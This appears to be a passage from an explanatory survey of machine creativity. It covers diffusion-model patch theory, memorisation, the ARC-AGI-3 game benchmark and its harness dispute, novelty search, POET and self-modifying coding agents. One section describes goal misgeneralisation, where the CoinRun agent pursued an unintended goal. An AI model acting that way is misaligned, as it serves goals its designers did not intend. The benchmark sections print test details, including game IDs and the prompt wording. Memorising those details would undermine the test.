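The photographs and faces are the most convincing cases, because shirts look so alike that even a copied training image matches the clothing outputs fairly well. For the U-Net trained on faces, the table uses the version of the theory in which patches keep their original positions, since the version that ignores position reached only 0.85. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, and a network that processes the whole image can use that.

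The theory also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula often made the same mistakes when it started from the same noise. Late in the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

The match was weaker for a U-Net with *self-attention*, which lets distant parts of the image affect each other. The median r² was 0.77, against 0.48 for the exact score. Many of these images looked like the predicted mosaic with part of it formed into a recognisable object, while others were coherent pictures that barely resembled the prediction. Kamb and Ganguli reused patch sizes from a different network, which may have reduced accuracy somewhat, but attention also violates the theory's main assumption.

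The patch formula is further from explaining how generators follow text prompts. The tested networks received either no instructions or a single category label. A generator that draws "a red cube on a blue sphere" has to arrange the whole picture to fit the sentence, and the formula has no mechanism for doing this.

### Whether the network or the data makes it local

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) accept that diffusion models work locally but dispute the reason. They found similar locality in the best possible linear denoiser, which has no convolutional filters. They argue that networks learn to rely on nearby pixels because neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated. The patterns of locality were very different on specialised datasets. A formula that bases its patches on these correlations matched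 a trained network better than earlier formulas had.

The network's architecture matters as well as the data. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces, varying the number of pooling layers. These layers shrink the image inside the network and so widen the patch of the image that each output pixel depends on. With two pooling layers, the U-Net produced badly distorted images. With three it made fairly realistic new faces, and with four it mostly copied training images. Patch size wasn't the only factor, since a U-Net with three pooling layers but fewer channels, and so less capacity, made blurred faces.

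The two results are compatible if the data determine which pixels are useful and the network's design determines how well it can use them. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model works only when its design suits the images it has to produce.

In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) showed that the rival patch formulas are versions of one general formula. They improved the predictions by replacing hard-edged patches with soft ones, in which some pixels count more than others. They also cite an earlier finding that separately trained diffusion models often turn the same starting noise into nearly identical images, even when trained on subsets that share no images. In that case, neither model can be copying a particular training image. The patch theory could account for this if both subsets contain similar small patches, as two large sets of faces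 probably would.

### When a model starts to copy

A U-Net that can see the whole image could in principle learn the exact score and copy its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that it usually doesn't train for long enough to do so. They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale images of faces from CelebA and checked the output during training. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

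A network with about four million parameters began producing good images after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. It began copying its training images after about 300 steps per image in the set. A model trained on 1,000 faces therefore makes good new images between about step 100,000 and step 300,000, while one trained on 10,000 faces does so until about step 3 million.

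The delay before copying grew with the size of the training set even when the network processed every image at every step, so it can't be due only to models with fewer training images seeing each one more often. Bonnaire and colleagues think the cause is the shape of the exact score, which is very jagged when there are many training images and little noise. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth approximation of the exact score is close to the score of faces in general. They take much longer to learn the jagged details that pull images towards individual training faces. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network can't represent those details and never copies, however long it trains.

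In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025) compared the training error of a model that memorises with that of one that generalises. They used the point where the two errors cross to predict how large a network must be before copying dominates.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (Marion and Wu, 2026) confirmed on CIFAR10 that the training time before a model starts copying its training images is proportional to the number of those images. Larger networks started copying sooner but also made better images before that point. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that big diffusion models avoid copying because their training sets are so large that training ends first. What models learn before they start copying is still an open question, which the patch theory partly answers for convolutional networks.

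Large models can still copy some of their training images. Bonnaire and colleagues cite studies in which Stable Diffusion and DALL·E did so. The usual quality scores, which measure how close a model's images are as a group to a set of real ones, would not reveal this. Marion and Wu found almost the same distances whether they compared the output with training images or with unseen ones, even as their model went from making new images to making copies. To detect copying, researchers have to search the training set for close matches.

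### What kind of creativity this is

In Boden's terms, the patch theory explains combinational creativity, although the only intelligible link between the pieces is that neighbouring patches fit together. Local fit is enough to produce a plausible texture or the edge of a sleeve, but it also allows errors such as a third trouser leg. The theory does not explain images that change the rules of a style.

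These small networks only recombine their training data, as the sceptics say. But recombination turned two images into millions, so knowing that a system only recombines its data is little help in judging how much it can produce.

Kamb and Ganguli's theory doesn't apply directly to language models. Most of them generate one token at a time instead of removing noise. They use attention, so a word can depend on another word thousands of words earlier, and they take word order into account, so they don't treat all positions alike. As Quanta Magazine points out, language models seem to be creative without either of the limits in the theory.

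*A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (Bechara, Neogi and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to diffusion models that work with tokens, a step towards text, but tested it only on images whose pixels were reduced to two, four or eight values. On CIFAR10 with eight values, the formula and a trained network agreed on the most likely value of a pixel 92% of the time with 3 × 3 patches, but only 82% with 7 × 7 patches. Larger patches have more possible versions, so the training set contains close matches for fewer of them. This problem is far worse for text, because nine tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 2 × 10⁴² sequences, whereas nine pixels with eight possible values can form about 134 million patches.

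Some diffusion models hide tokens and fill them in, instead of replacing them with random ones. For these models, the exact formula gives no result unless the visible tokens match a training patch perfectly, so Bechara and colleagues had to add a parameter fitted to the trained network. Their analysis does not cover models that use attention, which they leave for future work.

The findings about training time may carry over to text better. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that diffusion models trained on text, like those trained on images, generalise before they begin to memorise. Most chatbots produce text by a different process, but the result suggests that a model can go through a phase of producing new things without the patches that explain novelty in images.

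## ARC-AGI-3: games in which the goal is never stated

In all the experiments described so far, people told the system what to do or built the objective into its training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that test goal inference. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, how the objects on the screen behave and what counts as winning.

### From grid puzzles to games

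The AI researcher François Chollet began the ARC-AGI series in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar. A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report on the newest test. The best program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best in 2024 solved 53.5%. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take people about five minutes. The winning score was 24% in 2025 and 91% in 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

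The foundation, which Chollet runs with colleagues, doubts that all of this progress came from better reasoning. A program can check answers to grid puzzles, so a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The foundation believes something like this happened, intentionally or not. In one of the foundation's tests, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a puzzle as rows of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. If a model has trained on enough puzzles of the same kind, even an unpublished puzzle is no longer out-of-distribution for it.

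### Making a game that nobody has played

Each ARC-AGI-3 game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so reflexes don't matter. The designers assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall and bounce, that one shape can be inside another, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". In the game cd82, for example, the player has to rotate a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a target pattern, and learns this only by trying things. Every game has at least six levels, and the first is easy enough to serve as a lesson.

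To check that two games were different, the foundation asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs a 100-line solution but a single 100-line program could solve both, the games share so much that one of them adds little. This test compares the games only with one another. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games, but they could not compare their games with the unpublished training data of commercial models.

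They also ran programs that pressed buttons at random, to make sure a player couldn't win by luck. Their limit for these programs was one success in 10,000 attempts at a level, but they allowed a higher rate in the opening levels. Random play beats the first level of the game ls20, for example, about once in 355 attempts.

Anyone can play 25 of the games online. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its annual competition. The private games are harder and rely on different mechanics, so practice on the public ones should help less than it did with the grid puzzles. Scores on the public and private games are not comparable.

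### Scoring by number of actions

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. It kept a game only if at least two of its ten testers finished every level on their first encounter with it. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that a typical person can solve them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on the public games at about 48%.

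The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the upper-median player as the human baseline. If five people finished, that is the third best. A model's score for level l is:

S_l = (h_l / a_l)²

Here h_l is the number of actions in the human baseline and a_l is the number the model took. A level the model doesn't finish scores 0, and the score for any level has a cap of 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, the score is:

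E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

E also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the model finished. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games.

Suppose a game has six levels and the human baseline is 20 actions on each. A model finishes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 25 and level 3 in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, (20/25)² = 0.64 and (20/40)² = 0.25. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 21, or about 14%, although it finished half the levels. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as the median person. This saves money and barely lowers the model's score, since a level finished at that pace would earn only about 4%.

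Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason before each move for as long as its settings allow, and the score measures how much experience of the game it needed.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%, nor did two later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is the same simple software for every model, while the provider adapter lets a model use its company's system for remembering a long task.

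| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 0.40% | |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.20% | |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | 0.10% | |
| GPT-5.5 | before July 2026 | 0.43% | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | before July 2026 | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
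| GPT-6.2 Astra | by December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on 18 November. The foundation announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entrants had to publish their code and run it without internet access, which ruled out the large commercial models. According to Faisal, the team Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize went unclaimed.

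### What went wrong in 160 replays

The foundation can replay every move of a game alongside the model's written reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the findings from 160 replays of those two models playing the public games. Coding agents compared the reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person then checked the findings.

In the most common failure, a model learned what an action did but not how it served the goal. In the painting game cd82, Opus found by its fourth move that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target, and it scored 0%.

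The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20 for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and spent its moves testing that idea. This is close to concept shift, where a familiar input requires an unfamiliar response. A model that knew fewer video games might have made fewer of these mistakes.

In other games, a model won a level without understanding why. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level was forgiving enough that the mistake didn't matter, but the second required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus adapted its mistaken theory, clicked on each target to "fill" it, and never recovered.

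ARC Prize found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, whereas GPT-5.5 tended to generate many theories without committing to any. In ar25, a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5's reasoning included the mirror effect but then moved on to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The two models weren't tested in quite the same way, because GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning under the usual settings, so ARC Prize ran it in a special mode that prompted it to explain more.

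### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI offered a different explanation for the low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on simple puzzles seemed odd because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, a far longer game. OpenAI examined how the standard harness handled the model's memory and found two problems. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of the early moves.

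OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and *compaction* summarises a long history instead of cutting off the start. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, although the company has a commercial interest in higher scores. The people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. The explanation also complicates the replay analysis, because a model that loses its reasoning after each move will have more trouble applying what it learned on one level to the next. Some of the failures that ARC Prize attributed to the models may have come from the harness.

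The foundation kept the harness simple because its stated aim was to measure the model's intelligence, and a person who builds a harness for these games can put their own intelligence into it. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also found that special harnesses worked on some games and not at all on others. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but it scored 0% on BP35 with or without the harness.

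*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, shows how much a special harness can raise scores. Their harness prompts a model to work like a physicist by writing the rules of the game as a program, testing the program against what happens and using it to plan. It raised Sol's score on the public games to 95%. Two Claude models together reached 99%, with the stronger one replaying any game on which the weaker one had scored below 80. However, the designers of a harness can study the public games, and the instructions supply a good part of the strategy.

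Retained reasoning is different because OpenAI developed it for general use and it contains no advice about games. Chollet accepted this and, according to The Decoder, considers general settings fair if they are open to every customer. He acknowledged that different settings make companies harder to compare, but found this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

The foundation now publishes both figures. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness compares models under identical conditions, where each model must decide what to write in its visible notes. The foundation still thinks a truly general AI should manage under these conditions. The provider adapter measures how well a model does with the memory system its company built for it.

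With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. A better record of the game apparently helped more than extra reasoning about each move. The adapter runs cost less at every setting.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) objected to the use of that figure. Constantin is right that the harness accounts for most of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9%. But it only preserves and summarises the model's own work, so the model still had to discover the rules and the goal of every game. A more serious drawback is that outsiders can't see the reasoning the harness preserves, so they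 can't check how the model reached its conclusions.

A purpose-built harness can also help a much smaller system score well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model on a single graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

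### How Astra played

Under the standard harness, a model chooses which notes to carry forward, and Astra's notes were unusually compact. In s5i5, a game where the player lengthens, shortens and rotates coloured parts, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". It recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the length of the part with colour number 14. A plan in the same game listed three changes in order: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Other notes linked each operation to the coordinates of the button that performed it.

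Nobody had given Astra this notation, which let it keep track of the whole game in a few lines. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. The abbreviations resemble a programmer's shorthand, so the notation is probably a new combination of familiar parts. In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote its own tools. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go.

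With the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected AI systems, even when they succeeded, to need far more exploration than people. Once a frontier model understood a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person.

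Astra cost more per game than the human players. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. The human baseline represents a good but ordinary player on a first attempt, so the result doesn't show that Astra would beat the best players.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, had argued for years that AI systems need explicit symbolic models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he was pleased to see Astra build them. He said the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected problems in open-ended tasks where nothing checks the answer.

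### When a trained agent learns the wrong goal

An AI system can also infer the wrong goal, and the mistake may not show until its circumstances change. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a trained agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

The best-known example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Langosco, Koch and colleagues. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the agent practised on many different ones, but the coin was always at the far right. The agent became good at reaching it. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

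In training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so nothing in the agent's experience favoured the intended goal. When the researchers moved the coin in a small share of the training levels, the agent made the mistake much less often.

Opus made a similar error in ka59, where its theory about clicking fitted everything that happened on the first level and failed on the second. But an ARC-AGI-3 player forms its theory during the game, and a level that does not end is a sign that the theory is wrong. The CoinRun agent learned only in training, so running past the coin during the test did not change what it had learned.

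For the same reason, a high score on ARC-AGI-3 does not rule out goal misgeneralisation. It shows that a model can work out the goal a game's designer intended when the game keeps supplying evidence. It reveals little about which goals the model acquired in training, where two goals may have fitted the evidence equally well.

### What a perfect score shows

The results are strong evidence that models can handle unfamiliar tasks. The rules of a private game are not on the web, and a model can't win by recalling the solution to another game if the mechanics are different. A company could have made the format familiar by training its model on thousands of similar invented games, but the model would still have to learn the rules and goal of each private game while playing it. In March, the foundation wrote that even the latest reasoning models had limited ability to deal with new domains, and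 that is no longer true, at least for games of this kind.

Success in these games does not show that a model can set goals for itself, because a designer chose each game's winning condition and a player who pursues anything else scores nothing. A model that used the paint in cd82 to make a more interesting pattern than the target would have generated its own goal, but it would get 0%. ARC Prize sometimes describes the games as if they did test this ability. When it announced a mid-year prize, it wrote that they reward "the ability to set your own goals when the objective isn't clear".

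The model also knows that there is a goal, because the standard prompt begins with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It still has to work out what counts as winning and choose subgoals along the way. It gets much more help with this than a person starting an unfamiliar job, because the designers made the first level simple and reaching the next level confirms that a guess was correct.

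ARC Prize acknowledges these limits. It points out that the games are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that their mechanics and goals are closed. It does not regard Astra's score as proof of artificial general intelligence, and said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not be proof either.

In September, the foundation was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly uses its improved abilities to improve itself further. Faisal reports that the foundation now plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require a system to create new ideas as well as apply known ones. These tasks will be harder to score because the designers can't define success in advance for an idea that doesn't exist yet. In ARC-AGI-3, they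 knew what counted as winning and could count the moves.

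## Novelty search and POET: algorithms that invent their own problems

In ARC-AGI-3, a designer chose the winning condition of every game before any model played it. Some older algorithms work with much less direction. Novelty search rewards a program only for behaving differently from earlier programs, and POET generates obstacle courses while it trains simulated robots to cross them. Both come from research on *open-endedness*, which is inspired by the way biological evolution has produced new forms of life for billions of years without aiming at any of them.

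### How an objective can block the way to itself

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores them, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. The score usually measures progress towards an objective. For robots that must get through a maze, the score might be how close each one stops to the exit.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that scoring robots in a maze by how close they finish to the exit can prevent the search from ever reaching it. A robot that drives into a dead end beside the exit scores well, so its copies take over the population. The real route may first lead away from the exit, so robots that follow only its first part score badly and die out. Lehman and Stanley compare this to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. You get free by pushing them together, which at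 first seems to make things worse.

They use the term *stepping stones* for the intermediate results that lead to a solution without resembling it. A designer who knows the stepping stones can reward them directly, as researchers did with partial credit on the Manufactoria puzzles. For a harder problem, nobody may know what they are. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful a score based on it is for guiding the search.

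### The novelty score

Lehman and Stanley's alternative is to ignore the objective and reward new behaviour. The designer first chooses a *behaviour description*, a few numbers that summarise what a candidate did. In the maze experiments, these were the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The algorithm compares each new robot with the current population and with an *archive*, a permanent record of robots that were unusual when they first appeared. The novelty score is the mean distance to the k nearest of these:

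ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μ_k)]

Here x is the new robot's behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour. The maze experiments used k = 15 and the squared straight-line distance.

Suppose instead that k = 3 and the exit is at (10, 20). Robot A stops in a dead end at (10, 10), where earlier robots have stopped at (10, 9), (9, 10) and (11, 11). The squared distances are 1, 1 and 2, so its novelty is about 1.3. Robot B stops at (4, 2), and its nearest neighbours are at (7, 6), (6, 7) and (4, 8). The squared distances are 25, 29 and 36, so its novelty is 30. Novelty search therefore favours B, although an ordinary algorithm would favour A, which is 10 units from the exit while B is about 19. Novelty search also adds B to the archive if B's novelty is above a set threshold, which started at 6 in the maze experiments.

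As more robots stop near B, the score for stopping there falls. Once robots have stopped everywhere that is easy to reach, a robot can score well only by getting past an obstacle. The score does not depend on the exit. The program checks whether a robot has reached it only to determine when to end the run.

### Results in a deceptive maze

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with selection by distance to the exit and with random selection. They used the same evolutionary algorithm each time and changed only the score. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the exit.

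| Basis of selection | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Distance to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, while a search that rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than choosing robots at random.

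The last column shows when novelty search fails. With two outer walls removed, a robot could earn a high novelty score by wandering into empty space in a slightly different direction each time, without learning anything about mazes. In the closed mazes, the walls had limited how many new things a robot could do.

The behaviour description also matters. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because robots in different places could have the same description. A designer who describes robots by their final position has already decided that location matters, which is a considerable hint in a maze. But the hint doesn't have to be precise. Novelty search still did well when the description recorded only which of 16 large squares the robot ended in, and also when it contained 200 positions along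 the robot's route.

Novelty search also worked on a second task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had to learn to walk. Its robots walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for robots selected by distance walked. Novelty search was less reliable on harder mazes. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded 48 times on the hard maze, 39 times on a harder one and 24 times on the hardest.

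Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not reward improving a solution once it finds one, so they suggest using it to find a rough solution and then refining that solution with an ordinary objective.

### How POET works

The maze stays the same throughout a run of novelty search, but the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, or POET, changes the problems as well as the solutions. Wang, Lehman and colleagues tested it on two-dimensional obstacle courses in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). Each course has its own agent, a small neural network that controls a two-legged robot. A short list of numbers sets the course's features, including stump height, gap width and ground roughness. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or wasting effort, and loses 100 for falling. It solves a course by reaching the end with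 at least 230 points.

POET starts with one flat course and an untrained agent, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing the numbers that define existing ones. A course can have offspring only if its agent scores at least 200 on it. POET then tries that agent on each new course and keeps the course only if the score is between 50 and 300. A lower score means the course is too hard to learn from yet, and a higher one means it is too easy. The most unusual courses get priority, and the oldest ones drop out when there are too many.
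2. It trains each agent on its own course. The training method, evolution strategies, tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the network towards the copies that scored best.
3. It tries agents on each other's courses. If a visiting agent does better than the course's own agent, a copy of the visitor takes over.

In one run, the agent on a flat course learned to shuffle along without standing up fully. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where the copy kept tripping until it learned to stand and jump. POET later tested the copy on the flat course and replaced the shuffler with it. After further training, the copy scored 349, whereas the shuffler reached only 309 with the same amount of training and never learned to stand. Few people would think to add stumps to a course to teach a robot to walk on flat ground.

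### Courses that direct training could not solve

Wang and colleagues took five courses that POET had generated and solved, and made five attempts at each to train a new agent from scratch with evolution strategies. POET's own agents scored above 230 on all five courses.

| Course | Best score from direct training |
|---|---|
| Wide gaps | 17.9 |
| Rough ground | 39.6 |
| High stumps | 13.6 |
| Very large steps | 24.0 |
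| Rough ground with gaps and stumps | 19.2 |

The directly trained agents learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still, because that avoided the penalty for falling. They were stuck in the same way as a maze robot in a dead end.

A fairer comparison is with a curriculum that starts on flat ground and gets steadily closer to the target course. Wang and colleagues gave this method as much training as POET had used to solve each target. It often solved courses at the lowest of three difficulty levels but fell well short on the other two. When the researchers turned off transfer between courses, POET solved none at the highest level.

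These comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose the test courses from those it had already solved. POET might well fail on a difficult course that somebody else designed, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee reaching any particular target. The results do show that an indirect route can produce skills that the same training method fails to produce when applied directly to the target course.

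POET invents problems, but it doesn't invent goals in the fuller sense, because every course uses the same reward for moving forward efficiently. Wang and colleagues suggest that a later version could vary the reward too.

### When the new problems run out

POET can change only the parameters its designers gave it, and each has a maximum. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) found that the original version stopped producing new solvable challenges after about 20,000 rounds.

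Enhanced POET replaced the list of numbers describing each course with a small neural network that draws the ground and can grow more complex over time. With no list of numbers to compare, it judged a course's novelty by running all the agents on it and ranking their performance. An agent that walks with one leg raised might come last on flat ground, where its gait wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps. A course that puts the agents in an unfamiliar order probably poses a new kind of challenge. This test requires no knowledge of stumps or gaps, so researchers could use it in very different settings.

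Enhanced POET was still inventing and solving new courses when the experiment ended after 60,000 rounds. Progress slowed a little after 30,000 rounds, which Wang and colleagues attribute to harder courses taking longer to solve. But they expect that it too would eventually run out of new courses, because a robot with this body can cross only a limited range of ground.

In Boden's terms, POET is exploratory. It finds surprising things within a space of obstacle courses, but it can't turn the course into a maze or give the robot wheels. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) asks whether any AI system can go further and revise its own basic concepts, search space and standards of success.

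Giving an algorithm a larger space creates another difficulty, because most new problems are dull. Lehman and Stanley concede that novelty search could continue forever in a maze, producing robots that each stop in a slightly different place. POET's score limits of 50 and 300 exclude courses that are too hard or too easy for the current agents, but a problem of suitable difficulty can still be not worth solving.

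### Using a language model to judge what is interesting

People are good at recognising dull problems but find it hard to write down a rule for doing so. *OMNI* (2023) instead uses a language model, trained on a great deal of text about what people find interesting, to choose which of countless possible tasks an agent should learn next. This worked better than choosing tasks at random or only by how quickly the agent was improving.

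Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also generates environments as program code. Code can describe any world that the simulator can run, so the designers no longer have to list the possible obstacles. The simulator and the range of ideas the language model can generate still limit the environments.

It is unclear how well the model judges what is interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) notes that such systems rely on a model's judgement without comparing it with what people select. Lehman and Stanley's argument also implies that a model trained on existing writing may reject an idea that looks dull now but would have led to something important.

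### An archive of coding agents

The *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) uses an archive of agents that write software. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 proposal for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change will help. Nobody found a practical way to build one. The Darwin version makes a change and then tests whether it helped.

In each round, the system picks agents from the archive and has them modify their own code. It adds the successful new versions to the archive and discards the others. Because earlier agents remain available, the search can go back to one that wasn't the best at the time and develop it in another direction. But the agents can't change the rules for picking agents or maintaining the archive.

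Newer systems have worked on those rules. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure for a whole *clade*, which is an agent together with all its descendants. This follows from the idea of stepping stones, since an agent with a mediocre score may have excellent descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, another 2026 system, which can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and reports that this brought improvements in more than one domain.

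The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents have more freedom than POET's, since a program can rewrite itself in far more ways than a course's stumps can vary. But its purpose is narrower in one respect, because it looks for better ways to do a job that people chose rather than for new problems, as POET does.

### Defining open-endedness

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition. A system produces a series of artefacts, which might be obstacle courses, aircraft designs or strategies for a game. An observer who has seen the first t of them tries to predict artefact number T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error in that prediction and E its average over chance. The system is *novel* if there is always something harder to predict further ahead:

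for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

It is *learnable* if seeing more artefacts always improves the prediction:

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both novel and learnable. Suppose someone has watched POET produce 10 courses and would predict course 20 with an average error of 5. Novelty requires that their error be larger for some course after course 20, say 8. Learnability requires that their error for course 20 fall, perhaps to 3, once they have seen 15 courses.

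A television showing static fails the test, because an observer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to discover. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails too, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of new aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from it and a superintelligent alien would find nothing new in it.

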